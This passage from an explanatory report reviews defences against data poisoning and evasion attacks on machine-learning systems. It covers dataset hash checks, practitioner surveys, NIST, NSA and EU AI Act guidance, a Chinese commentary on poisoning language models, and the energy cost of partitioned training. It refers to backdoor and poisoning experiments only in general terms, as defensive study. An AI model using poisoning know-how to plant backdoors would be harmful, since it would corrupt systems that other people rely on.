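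Unlike the filters described earlier, hash checks don't need the poison to look unusual, because even a perfectly disguised image has the wrong hash. But they can't detect poison that was already there when the maintainer collected the data, so they complement filtering rather than replace it.

Strict checks also discard a lot of harmless data, because websites often resize or re-encode their pictures. Carlini and colleagues found that about 183 million of LAION-400M's 408 million images had changed noticeably by August 2022, and none of the changes they sampled looked malicious. Rejecting every altered image would have removed at least 45% of the collection.

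Six of the ten datasets in the study now follow the researchers' recommendations on hashes, but three large datasets released after the paper first appeared did not include hashes. Two older face datasets did, but almost none of the third-party download tools for them checked the hashes. For Wikipedia, the researchers suggest taking snapshots in random order or holding back recent edits until moderators can check them.

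### What practitioners report

Surveys of people who build AI systems give some idea of how often attacks happen. Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*, interviewed developers and security staff at 28 organisations, ten of them in cybersecurity. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, surveyed 139 practitioners about attacks they had seen or feared. Most of the same team then asked 271 practitioners about who could access their data and models. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) compares the answers with the assumptions in research papers.

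| Survey | Sample | Result on poisoning | Result on evasion | Result on defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues, 2020 | 28 organisations | 10 chose it as the attack that would affect them most | 2 chose it | 22 of 25 did not secure their machine-learning systems |
| Grosse and colleagues, 2022 | 139 practitioners | 2 described a case | 3 described a case | counted general measures such as documentation and incident response |
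| Grosse and colleagues, 2023 | 271 practitioners | 6.6% said their training data was open to outsiders | 39.5% said outsiders could query their model | asked about access, not defences |

None of these surveys reports how many organisations use filtering, adversarial training or both.

The 2020 interviews suggest that practitioners worried more about poisoning than evasion, although the published counts total 29 answers for 28 organisations. Four of these answers named backdoors, which the interviewers counted separately from poisoning. Kumar and colleagues suggest that Tay's fame may explain the concern about poisoning, and one financial company mentioned Tay. Some security analysts assumed that popular machine-learning software was already protected against such attacks.

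In the 2022 survey, 17.3% of respondents said someone had got around one of their AI systems, but many of the incidents they described were data breaches or ordinary hacking, or were too vague to classify. Two of the three evasion cases concerned image-recognition errors in self-driving vehicles, and the respondents doubted that anyone had caused the errors deliberately. In the clearer of the two poisoning cases, workers hired to label training data felt threatened by automation and stalled or sabotaged the work. The respondent said this harmed the models but gave no measurements. A hash would not help against sabotage by the people who create the labels, but a filter might catch some of the wrong labels.

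Another respondent described a malware detector that got worse because one family of malware had become too common in its training data. The cause was a badly configured filter, not an attack. Without an investigation, a team could easily confuse an accident like this with poisoning.

The 2023 survey raises doubts about how well laboratory tests match real threats. Most of the poisoning papers that Grosse and colleagues examined assumed an attacker who could alter 10% to 30% of the training data. The researchers estimate that at most 10.7% of respondents drew that share of their data from public sources. About 20% of respondents drew a smaller share, and about 30% used no public data. Most of the attacks in A-ABL's main tests also altered 10% of the training data. Results for attacks that alter 1% or less are therefore more relevant to many companies.

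Only 4.7% of respondents said that outsiders could access both their training data and their model's inputs. The share of systems exposed to both poisoning and evasion is probably higher. Among respondents who kept their final training data closed, about 17% still took more than half of it from public sources, where an attacker could have altered it before they collected it. Almost half of all respondents also fine-tuned third-party models.

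Smaller studies offer some reasons why companies don't use defences. Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023) interviewed practitioners for *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy* and blamed a lack of motivation and training, difficulty in judging the risk, and organisations that put other goals first. Kakkad and colleagues surveyed 12 professionals, some of whom they recruited at a 2023 conference, and found that those educated in security were more concerned about attacks. Being educated in machine learning made no clear difference, but 12 people are too few to settle the question.

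Even a company that used both defences and found no backdoors would not know whether the defences had worked, because they might have missed an attack or nobody might have attacked. Similarly, Reddit told AdNews that recent improvements had caught about 25,000 fake posts and comments, but that figure doesn't show how many got through or what a model would have learned from the ones removed. A developer could get better evidence by adding harmless, marked poison to its own data, training with each defence switched on and off, and testing what the models had learned.

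### Official advice and law

The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues (2025), which companies aren't required to follow, lists adversarial training among the defences against evasion and data sanitisation among those against poisoning. A company that faces both attacks could reasonably conclude that it needs both defences. The taxonomy supports each with published research and describes failures as well as successes, but it is a reference work and doesn't set out a tested way to combine them.

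*AI Data Security*, published in May 2025 by the US National Security Agency and partner agencies in the US, Australia, New Zealand and the UK, concentrates on the data. It recommends tracking provenance, checking hashes, using digital signatures, and applying anomaly detection and data sanitisation before training. It does not add adversarial training as a second layer. Its discussion of web data draws on the work on expired domains and Wikipedia snapshots, which is good evidence that attackers could poison such data, but not that the recommended filters would detect the poisoning.

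Articles for businesses can blur the same distinction between real attacks and experiments. *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning* (Anand, 2026) uses the 250-document result to warn companies, although that result comes from an experiment in which researchers deliberately poisoned the models.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act is binding, but it applies only to "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or to run critical infrastructure. It requires providers to take measures, where appropriate, against both data poisoning and adversarial examples. It doesn't name filtering or adversarial training, so providers may use other methods. According to the Act's introductory text, components used only for cybersecurity don't count as safety components of critical infrastructure, so many malware detectors probably fall outside these rules.

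Article 15 was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The "digital omnibus", a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, moves this to no later than 2 December 2027 for the Act's listed high-risk uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

*治理“AI污染”要防管结合* (2026), a June commentary on "AI pollution" in China's People's Daily, mentions media reports of a covert trade in poisoning AI models and notes that a campaign by the national internet regulator treats data poisoning as a priority. The commentary calls for stricter data screening and better records of where data came from. It also recommends using anomaly detection and adversarial training together, so that models are better at recognising abnormal data and harder to poison.

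This advice goes beyond what has been tested. The commentary cites no experiment. Adversarial training doesn't normally help a model recognise abnormal data, and it can strengthen some backdoors. The commentary is also about language models, and none of the experiments described earlier tested the two defences together against poisoned data in such models. The advice may still be right, but developers who followed it would have to test it themselves.

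### The energy cost of a defence

Defences also use electricity. In *The energetic cost of mitigating AI attacks in cellular networks*, Losada, Luo-Chen and colleagues (2026) measured the electricity use of Deep Partition Aggregation. This method splits the training set into parts, trains a separate model on each and lets the models vote, so each poisoned example can affect only one vote.

The researchers are interested in the software that manages mobile phone networks, but they ran the test on CIFAR-10 images. With 15 models, accuracy stayed around 80%, and the attack caused less than 1% of its intended errors until more than 15% of the data was poisoned. When 40% was poisoned, the attack caused 28% of its intended errors. Splitting the data among 500 models increased energy use by over 200 watt-hours, or just over 10%, and reduced accuracy to about 50%. The amount of poisoned data had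 no clear effect on energy use.

The extra energy is modest because each of the 500 models trains on only a small part of the data. But Losada and colleagues compare two versions of the same defence and give no energy figure for training without it, so how much energy the defence adds is unknown. They tested neither a filter that removes examples nor adversarial training.

If energy use rises in proportion to the number of gradient calculations, adversarial training would account for nearly all the extra electricity used by a combination like A-ABL. A team that already needs adversarial training to defend against evasion could then add the filter with very little extra electricity.
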